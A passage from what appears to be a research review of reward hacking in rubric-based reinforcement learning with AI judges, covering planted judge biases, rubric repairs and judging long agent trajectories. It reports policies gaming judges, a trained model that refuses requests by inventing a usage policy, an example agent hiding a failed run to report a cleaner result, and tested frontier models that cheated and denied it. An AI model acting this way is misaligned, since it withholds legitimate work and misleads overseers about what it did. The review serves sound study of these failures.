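Quality fell less when models trained against a stronger judge. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality dropped by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training against the weaker judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 after training against the stronger one. Even in science with the stronger judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons.

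The researchers blame the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or other faults. Listing every way an answer could be misleading or padded is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention.

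The policy's behaviour fits this account. During training, the share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of fault-avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 26% to 60%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not retrain the policy on rubrics that gave more weight to faults, which would have tested the explanation directly. When they followed individual prompts through training, answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. The policy may therefore have been making more claims rather than becoming less accurate. Whether a longer answer with more true and more false claims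 is worse depends on who uses it, although in medicine the errors could matter a great deal.

When judging without a rubric, the judges also had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable way to judge medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller majority.

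On HealthBench conversations, the preference was much weaker. The judges without rubrics favoured the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that had a winner, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers connect the weaker pattern with HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. But the rubrics can't explain the ratings, because these judges didn't see them and the policy hadn't trained on them. A likelier reason is that answers to these conversations became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts.

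The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a stronger judge applying the same rubric cannot remove it, so the rubric has to change. Yang and colleagues drop criteria at random during training, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric's defects before training begins.

### Planting a bias and waiting

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit, or when. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, a system that lets them choose the judge's bias. This is the experiment in which policies exploited six of eight planted biases.

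One judge scores each answer with a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where *b* is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main runs. The researchers record the clean score separately, so they can see when the policy starts to profit from the bonus instead of from better work. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B played both judges.

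How long a policy took to find a bias depended on how the feature was related to good work. Wang and colleagues measured this relationship over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer had it. A value of 0.5 means the odds were half as high among good answers as among poor ones.

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) |
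|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Three-part format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Closing phrases such as "feel free" | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Polite, reassuring tone | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words, such as "empower" | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |

A likely explanation is that features common in good answers spread as the policy improves, which gives the bonus more examples to reinforce. If good answers rarely contain the feature, the two parts of the reward conflict. Six cases are too few to establish a rule. In the two settings where exploitation never began, the feature was rare for the task, and the researchers think exploitation might have begun in a longer run.

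The biases that took longest to find did the most harm. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. It still improved slightly with the closing-phrase bonus (44.4) and the tone bonus (43.2), but fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. Self-praise was also the most damaging bias on IFBench, a test of instructions that a program can check, where the score dropped from 31.7 to 23.7. If these runs had ended at step 400, the researchers would have missed the worst exploitation in both tasks.

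A bonus of 0.5 is large, and real biases may be subtler. With a bonus of 0.3, the policy still exploited the closing phrase, but began at step 133 instead of step 91. The policy's ability also mattered. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise but only 66% for the three-part format. After the policy discovered the format, it also spread much more slowly than the other features, whatever the size of the bonus. A more capable policy would presumably find the format easy, which gives some support to the idea that more capable policies can exploit a wider range of biases.

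The researchers also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when exploitation began, without access to the clean score. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and it cost about five cents a run. Simpler monitors, which checked fixed samples from the logs, missed exploitation in three of the six runs. But all six runs contained exploitation, so the test didn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

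### When the gold standard is another model

Nearly all these measurements use an AI model as the gold standard. Wang and colleagues checked the clean judge by having two coauthors score answers from 24 training steps, and its scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average. Mahmoud and colleagues did a larger check, with about 3,200 expert marks in each field. Panel members had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria) of 79 to 81, which is in the range of agreement between human experts.

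But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 as well, so the expert marks give no reason to think that any panel member is more accurate than the stronger training judge. When the panel and that judge disagree, the panel may be wrong. Even a unanimous panel scored only about 80. The researchers call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a single dissenting panel member keeps a case out of the count, but the rates are lower bounds only if the panel seldom rejects work that experts would accept. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is better supported, since that judge scored only 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

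The experts also marked answers from GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to score well with a judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that such training can make a gold-standard judge fail. Theirs was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also Scale AI's stronger judge. They used its scores to train smaller judges, then trained policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

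When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, every policy ended up exploiting them. Larger judges delayed this and let the gold score peak higher, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, with or without rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B. Judges that learned to reason from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning seemed to solve the problem, because the gold score kept rising with the training reward.

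When the researchers read the answers, they found that one trained model, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. It did this in every answer they inspected, more than 100 in all. GPT-OSS-120B gave these refusals high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against them. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the trained Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

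The gold scores of policies trained against the reasoning judges rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Scale AI's runs ended at about step 475, which may partly explain why there was no upward trend under GPT-OSS-120B, although the two set-ups differ too much to be sure. Scale AI's judge graded responses on specific criteria, and a refusal would have failed most of them.

Another gold standard missed a more obvious fault. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used judges of various sizes to train policies to write stories, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes to supply the gold score. In one run, 94% of the stories from the highest-scoring checkpoint began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would notice the repetition at once, but a judge that compares two stories at a time is unlikely to penalize it.

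Another weakness of the Scale AI experiment is that the researchers trained each configuration only once, so their error bars reflect the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain the contrast between the judges, because the contrast appeared in both fields. The decline on HealthBench under the weaker judge is less certain because it was only 0.015, although all five checkpoints after the peak scored lower.

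The policies in most of this work are also small by current standards, and results may differ for frontier models. Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence that the gap is not limited to small policies or AI gold standards. They found it in a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy graded with an answer key.

### What each forecast gains

The gap grew in both fields under a weaker judge, and a better judge reduced the loss of quality without eliminating it, which supports the view that exploitation will limit training. There is less evidence that more capable policies make the problem worse. The rate climbed equally at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the story-writing experiments, the effect of policy size depended on the judge. With judges that reasoned before deciding, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion one at about step 320, while smaller policies were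 still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies wrote better stories, according to the gold model.

Changing the judge at Scale AI was enough to stop the exploitation rate from rising, which supports the forecast that judges will keep pace. Larger judges also helped in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. But developers need to know which judge will train a better policy, and accuracy on a fixed test did not predict this well. Judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, yet the policies they trained reached a lower peak in seven of eight comparisons. One judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. These policy rankings depend on the Reddit-trained model, and a check with a different AI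 judge was inconclusive.

Haosen Wang trained two small policies against AI judges and detected no improvement in either one's accuracy on new mathematics problems. Wang then repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, and this control is the most useful result for those who think the main limit lies elsewhere. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges had limited its improvement. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy improved by only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so even a perfect reward did not clearly help it. Its limit may have been the base model or the length of training. This control cannot be run on open-ended tasks, because they have no answer key.

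## Can judges be repaired as fast as models exploit them?

When developers repair a reward each time the policy exploits it, training becomes a loop: the policy finds a flaw, someone notices it, the developers change the rubric or the judge, and training resumes. Repairs keep pace if the policy's gold score rises on each pass and the passes don't take steadily more effort. Most published repairs deal with only part of the loop. Some make flaws less rewarding to exploit, so that nobody has to notice them, some look for flaws before training begins, and others rewrite the criteria during training.

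### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues used in the medical runs described earlier, works without anyone identifying a flaw. It adds three steps to ordinary GRPO training:

1. For each prompt, remove a random share *f* of the rubric's criteria, but keep at least three.
2. Score all 16 answers to the prompt on the criteria that remain.
3. Draw a new selection at the next training step.

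All answers to a prompt must be scored on the same selection, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores from different tests. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

Its effect shows up in an answer's lead over the average of its group. Let *w* be a criterion's weight and δ the amount by which the answer beats the group's average on that criterion. If training drops each criterion independently with probability *f*, the lead *u* has this mean and variance:

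$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another by 1 point on each of six criteria. With *f* = 0.5, both lead by 3 points on average, but the first lead is always either 6 or 0. Its standard deviation is 3, compared with 1.2 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better on many criteria than from answers that exploit one. On average, though, every lead shrinks by the same factor, so a flawed criterion still pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Dropout can slow exploitation, but it doesn't fix the flawed criterion that causes it. Yang and colleagues offer this account as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

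They tracked four quantities during training: the gold score, the proxy–gold gap, the overclaim fraction (the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects), and the reward under the full rubric on the training prompts. This last quantity shows whether a repair has merely slowed learning. The table gives gold scores in percent, and the late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

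| Policy and field | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout also lowered the overclaim fraction in every setting and hardly changed the full-rubric reward. But quality still declined. Between its peak and step 600, the largest science policy lost 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have had a policy that scored 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Finding that peak requires a gold judge, so dropout is most useful to developers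 who don't have one. Dropout's advantage lasted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the data.

The medical gains are less certain than they look in the table. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run that dropped half the criteria, the late score was 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training without dropout. They ran nearly every other configuration only once. The largest science policy's gains of 6 to 7 points are about twice this difference between identical runs, so they are more likely to be real.

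Random omission works poorly when a rubric has redundant criteria. If three criteria test for the same thing and *f* is 0.5, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit, which raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout finished 1.1 points ahead.

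They also tested an opposite method, POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differ most. Late in training, its medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 of unmodified training. This may be because those criteria are often the ones the policy is learning to exploit. But this was a single run of a simplified version, and the gap is smaller than the difference between the repeated runs.

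### Attacking the rubric before training

A rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris and places it in Asia would then get full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a system called RubricArmor that searches for such answers before a policy can learn to write them:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task, and names the defect.
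2. A judge marks the answer with the rubric. If it gets full marks, another model, which can't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

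The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Repair raised the share of pairs that the rubrics ranked correctly from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out the bad answer. When it only described possible defects, accuracy reached 71.7%. Repair made the rubrics only slightly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one of the benchmarks.

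They then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 chatbot prompts. The most independent test was HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 did the grading:

| Policy | Before training | Trained on unrepaired rubrics | Trained on repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

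Training on unrepaired rubrics raised scores by less than a point, while training on repaired ones raised them by 2 to 3.3 points. But with 128 prompts per update and three passes through the data, each policy received only about 47 updates. In the medical experiments described earlier, gold scores rose for 200 steps or more before they fell. So the test shows that repaired rubrics produce larger gains early in training, but not whether they resist exploitation for longer.

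RubricArmor reports that accuracy levelled off after a few rounds of attack and repair, and interprets this as convergence. But the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played the attacker, the repairer and both checkers. The attacks may have stopped succeeding because the rubrics were sound, or because this attacker could not find their remaining flaws. A policy in a long training run makes far more than seven attempts to exploit a rubric.

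### Rewriting criteria during training

A system that runs during training can see what the policy does, whereas an attacker has to guess. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini compared pairs of answers while a 7-billion-parameter policy trained, and turned the differences into new criteria. The policy scored higher than one trained on fixed, human-written rubrics. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the advantage didn't come from training on the test's own standards, although an AI model still did the marking.

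In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to an agentic task, training an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports with citations. For each question, a rubric-writing model uses its own search results to write initial criteria, which apply throughout training. At every training step, it reads all the policy's attempts, including what they found online, and proposes more criteria. These either reward useful information that one attempt found and others missed, or penalize faults such as copying sources word for word to earn a better citation score. The system then discards any added criterion on which all the attempts score the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which scores differ most.

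The model averaged 53.9 after supervised training and 65.6 after reinforcement learning on four benchmarks with human-written or human-checked rubrics. Only a small part of this gain seems to come from rewriting the criteria. When Shao and colleagues trained for 2,500 steps with the initial criteria alone, the average on three of the benchmarks was at most 2 points lower, although the difference was widening.

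The repairs also worked without a stronger model. In one run, Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, wrote the criteria and judged the reports. After 1,000 steps the average had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini judged. When it wrote the criteria, Qwen3-8B saw only the finished reports, not the searches behind them, so its main advantage may have been comparing several reports at once. The DR Tulu runs are good evidence that frequent repair can sustain training for thousands of steps, but weaker evidence about exploitation, because the researchers didn't measure how much of the reward was undeserved.

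DR Tulu keeps the criteria on which attempts differ most. This approach resembles POW3R, which did badly in Yang and colleagues' test. DR Tulu also has permanent criteria and penalizes newly discovered faults, which may offset the danger, but no experiment has separated the effects of these parts.

Checking every criterion takes more work as rubrics grow. Reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic avoids this by training a second model to name only the most likely fault in each output, such as a false statement or a case a program fails to handle. An external check then tests whether the fault is real, and both models learn from the result. The method has improved factual accuracy in text and correctness in code with fewer checks. If the external check is reliable, the critic gains nothing by inventing faults, as critics sometimes did in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments. But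 there is no such check for a complaint that a report misses the point.

### Learning criteria from expert writing

If language models share a mistaken idea of good writing, a model asked to find flaws in a rubric will miss the same flaws as the judge. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found signs of a shared mistake in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta. They removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges saw each pair in both orders and preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. With rubrics generated in the standard way by GPT-5.6, the model's section scored higher every time.

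The researchers' solution was to revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the originals won:

1. A model follows the instructions to write a rubric for the missing section, using the rest of the paper.
2. A judge scores the original and the replacement with that rubric. The gap is the original's score minus the replacement's.
3. An optimizer, which is another language model, sees the gap and the cases where the replacement won. It revises the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
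4. The process repeats, and the researchers keep the best version.

A length limit on the instructions forces the optimizer to consolidate criteria instead of adding more. In a trial with seven rounds of revision, the optimizer worked on eight papers and the researchers tested the results on five others. The gap on those five began at −4.2, turned positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth.

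The early rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that retold the whole paper met more criteria than one whose author had deliberately left things out. Mahmoud and colleagues blamed much the same fault for their policy's padded answers. The later rubrics rewarded selection and concision, and here changing the criteria did change the verdicts.

The method assumes that the original sections are better than the models' replacements. No blind readers compared the two, so the judges might sometimes have been right to prefer the models' sections. The learned rubrics scored the human sections higher than GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in papers rated as well written, by 0.95 in average papers and by only 0.37 in poorly written ones. This supports the rubrics, because one that merely detected human authorship should have favoured the human sections by about the same margin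 in all three groups.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with these rubrics, using a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. In a blind comparison, readers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's 16 times to 2. They preferred its continuations of published stories 19 times to 1. Jason Weston, a senior author, announced in September 2026 that the team had "solved the AI slop problem" (slop is fluent but low-quality AI text). Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence for this claim was 38 judgments.

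The researchers themselves were the readers in both tests, and the paper sections came from their own papers. They were experts on the content, but they also knew what the training rewarded and may have recognized the untrained model because it tended to summarize the whole paper. With only 18 comparisons, 16 wins are compatible with a true preference rate as low as 65%. Neither test included a model trained on ordinary rubrics, so the tests don't show how much the expert-aligned criteria added.

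Wikipedia articles were much harder. On a scale where the human text scores 10, training raised the model's score from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without that training. Li and colleagues suspect that the training judge was too weak. The model may also have scored low because it received only the article's title and a section heading, so it had to supply the facts from memory. In the other tasks, it could draw on the rest of the paper or the story so far. A better judge wouldn't help much if a 27-billion-parameter model doesn't know the facts it needs.

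The story-writing model had a different problem that didn't show in its rubric score. The score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. It also wrote even fewer paragraphs, when it had already written too few. The researchers found this by counting. When they added a program that rewarded the model for matching the human text more closely on such measures, the average sentence shortened to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. A mechanical verifier can therefore repair part of a learned reward with little effort, once someone has thought of what to measure.

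### Going round the loop more than once

For paper sections, Li and colleagues went through the whole loop. They wrote rubrics against the current model, trained on them, wrote new rubrics against the improved model, and trained again on both sets. They then wrote a third set and used it only for testing. GPT-5.6 judged the results, on a scale where the human original scores 10:

| Rubrics | Untrained model | After one round of training | After two rounds |
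|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Round 2 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Round 3 (never used in training) | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round of training, the model appeared to write better than the human authors. The second set of rubrics revealed a fault introduced by that training, which lowered the model's score by 3.4 points. A second round of training removed the fault but only returned the model to its original score on those rubrics. On the third set, which gives the fairest measure of progress, the score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, the same as Claude 5.5 Opus, and all of the improvement came in the second round.

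On each new set of rubrics, the model it was meant to expose scored below the human writers, by 1.9, then 3.0, then 0.4. Three numbers that rise and then fall are too few to show whether the gap is shrinking, and scores on different rubrics may not be comparable. The method is supposed to stop when the optimizer can no longer find a gap, but a weak optimizer could miss a gap that exists. In a comparison of optimizers on the same task, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found rubrics that favoured the human writers, while Meta's own Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to do so.

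Ye and Benton (2026) studied the loop more directly in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained a policy until its gold score fell, collected new expert feedback on its latest outputs, updated the judge and resumed training. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. In each case, the judge was a copy of the starting model. A stronger Claude Opus model stood in for the human expert and supplied the gold score.

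As an upper limit, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. They then measured how much of that improvement each cheaper method recovered:

| Reward used in training | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge, stopped near its peak | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with rubrics rewritten after feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Judge fine-tuned on the feedback | 80–100% | 100% |

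The researchers rewrote the rubric over four iterations. For stories, the first rewrite helped, but later ones hardly did. For experiment plans, rewriting the rubric was no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has optimized against a judge, it becomes harder to correct the judge's ratings of that policy's work by changing the judge's prompt. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, too, GPT-OSS-120B kept approving invented usage policies after the researchers rewrote its instructions.

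Fine-tuning, which changes the judge's weights, continued to work over repeated updates. But a judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as the most expensive fine-tuned version. The expert's written comments alone were as useful as the comments and scores together.

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to assess a repaired judge before training on it. For a small training step, they derive an approximate change in the average gold reward *J*:

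$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{gold}}\, A_{\text{proxy}}\right]$$

Here η is the step size, *R* is the expert's score for an answer, and *A* is the judge's score for that answer minus the average for its prompt. The gold reward should rise if the judge and the expert tend to prefer the same answers. In the story runs, this agreement fell during training, and rewriting the judge's prompt generally didn't restore it to its original level. Judges with higher agreement usually trained better policies, but quality sometimes fell even when agreement was positive. The formula describes only one step, and the policy changes with every step.

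These experiments are the closest anyone has come to showing that repairs can keep up, and fine-tuning passed the test. However, the expert was a language model with its own biases, so a policy that fully satisfies it may not satisfy a person. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice. Even with the expert's own scores, which served as the upper limit, longer training made the outputs repetitive, and the researchers had to choose the stopping point themselves.

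### The cost of noticing

Models can already write new criteria, but choosing among them and finding out when the old ones have failed take more expert time than writing them. Ye and Benton needed only 10 expert gradings to rewrite a story rubric. They used another 800 to choose among candidate rubrics, and 100 more after every 50 training steps to check whether quality had started to fall.

Fine-tuning needs more feedback. For stories, the version with the fewest gradings used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 at each update, with one update every 500 steps. If a human expert needed 15 minutes per story, each update would take 375 hours, which a large company could afford. The researchers fixed the number of gradings per update in advance, so the experiment can't show whether later repairs need more feedback than earlier ones. The story runs with less feedback also became unstable in later rounds,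 which is partly why they recovered only about 80% of the improvement.

It would be cheaper to have AI agents look for flaws. Wang and colleagues' monitoring agent was good at finding biases that the researchers had planted. But another part of Meta's report, HackBench, tests whether research agents can locate reward hacking, and Li and colleagues conclude that current agents can't do this well enough.

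Meta's method needs less new expert work because it uses existing writing. A company can collect thousands of good papers and novels without paying anyone to grade them. The method works only while the human examples are clearly better than the policy's output, and with poorly written papers that gap had nearly disappeared. It also needs examples in which an expert completed the same task from the same starting material as the policy. A company can easily make such examples by removing a section from a published paper. They are much harder to find for a legal negotiation or a month of research, because the finished document omits most of what the expert knew and tried.

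## Are long agentic tasks harder to judge?

Most of the gaps measured so far come from single answers, which a judge can read from beginning to end. An agent that works for hours leaves a plan, tool calls, log files, abandoned attempts and its own summary. The record may be too long for the judge to read closely, and the mistake that matters may be in a file that the summary doesn't mention. But the judge can also check this work by opening the files and rerunning the code, which it can't do with an essay.

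### A good report with a missing run

Suppose a company asks an agent whether a new data filter improves one of its models. The agent trains the model three times with the filter. Accuracy rises by 1.8 points in one run and 2.2 in another, but falls by 4.6 in the last. The agent notes that the last run looks unstable, moves its log to a folder of old files, and reports that the filter improves accuracy by 2.0 points on average. Over all three runs, accuracy falls by 0.2 points on average.

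A judge grades the report with a rubric that gives weight 4 to a clear answer, 3 to a description of the method and 3 to a discussion of limitations. The polished report meets every criterion and scores 1.0. In another attempt, the agent writes a candid report that describes all three runs and concludes that they disagree too much to settle the question. The judge gives it no credit for a clear answer, so it scores 0.6. GRPO then makes reports like the polished one more likely.

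The company could add a criterion that the conclusion must take account of every run. This won't help if the judge sees only the report, which omits the failed run. Even with the whole record, the judge has to work out why the agent set the run aside. If a disk had failed halfway through, leaving the run out would have been correct, but the evidence might be one line in a log among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

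The score also gives little information about which step mattered. GRPO makes the same adjustment for every token the agent wrote, so a score of 1.0 reinforces both the careful training code and the decision to move the log. The policy can also drift further over a long trajectory, since KL adds up over the steps.

Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable check. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

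### How accuracy changes with length

AgentRewardBench is a collection of expert-labelled web agent trajectories. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges tested on it. In the shortest third of the trajectories, the judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes. In the longest third, which includes attempts that hit a length limit, they recognized 18% to 48%.

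Length may not be the cause, as the paper warns. Longer attempts may involve harder tasks or different kinds of failure, and two of the judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are old by current standards. The figures also measure missed successes, which usually harm training less than undeserved credit does but could still distort it. If a judge recognizes success more often in short attempts, GRPO will favour short attempts even when a longer one is just as good. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for the opposite bias by padding a correct trajectory with extra steps and checking whether the judge prefers the padded version.

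Developers can't reliably correct for a judge's errors by measuring its error rates once, because the judge makes different mistakes on different agents' trajectories. The analysis of AgentRewardBench estimated each agent's success rate using the judge's error rates on the other agents, and the estimates were off by up to 18.6 percentage points. A policy's trajectories also change during training, so a correction that worked early in a run may fail later.

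More recently, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that reward models and AI judges did much worse on long trajectories. It tested them on pairs of trajectories in which agents used tools over 2 to 64 turns. The worse trajectory in a pair might give a fluent answer that contradicts what a tool returned.

People found some of the comparisons harder too. Two annotators chose between the same trajectories, and their agreement was 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests and 0.71 for complex planning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary trajectories may be harder to compare than these, because the researchers discarded pairs on which their AI labellers could not reach a clear verdict.

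Finding the mistake is harder than noticing that something went wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to label each step of an agent's work and identify the first error. On the longest quarter of trajectories, accuracy on individual steps dropped by 3.8 to 13.5 points, and accuracy at finding the first error by 10.8 to 21.7. The models often overlooked small factual errors in long texts and had trouble telling useful exploration from wasted effort. A Gemini model that reasoned before answering lost relatively little accuracy, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

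*DeFA* (2026) introduced a method for tracing a failure to the step that caused it. The method found the exact step in 45.8% of trajectories with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130, and the rival methods did worse. Although random guessing would be right at most 3% of the time on the longer trajectories, the method is still wrong too often to be used to decide which of a policy's decisions should change.

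Some apparent failures of judgment come from a lack of information. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses 400 trajectories from a simulated support desk, where the faults are known exactly. Some of these faults leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with such faults, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the same share of the matching runs without faults because the text it read was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

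So a fairly small judge can judge perfectly when it has the record and goes through it. But the support desk is much simpler than a research project. Mohammadi also inserted the faults into correct runs, whereas a policy in training may learn to produce faults that its judge overlooks. Computer-use agents are closer to the hard case because their trajectories run to hundreds of steps. The judge in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has to decide, in one reading of the trajectory, which of dozens of subgoals each step serves and whether that step makes progress.

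Developers have nevertheless used judges of this kind in training. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to use several tools in parallel, compared its judge with human labels on 100 trajectories. The judge matched the labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness, and the researchers call the reward reliable. But Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge agreed with its reference judges about as often, and their policy exploited it, so agreement of about 80% on a fixed sample doesn't guarantee that a reward will stay reliable through a long training run.

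Testing judges on trajectories can still help developers choose between them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods, each with five language models, on recordings of agents using phone apps. No method was always best, but judges that did better on the benchmark also trained better agents. Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, found that a story judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to the quality of the policy it would train. The results may differ because success on a phone task is usually a matter of fact, such as whether the agent set the alarm.

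### Scoring each stage of a research task

DR Tulu, the research agent described earlier, gets its rubric score from the final answer alone. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, divide the work into planning, research, review and answering, and have a judge score each stage. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to mark these stages in its output, by imitating Gemini 3.1 Pro. During reinforcement learning, the judge compares several attempts at the same question, writes criteria for each stage, and gives each attempt a score from 0 to 1 on each. The training signal for stage *k* is

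$$G_k = \sum_{j \ge k} \lambda_{k,j} R_j$$

where *R* is the judge's score for a stage and λ sets how much credit stage *k* gets for its own score and for those of later stages. A stage always counts its own score in full. GRPO then compares attempts separately at each stage.

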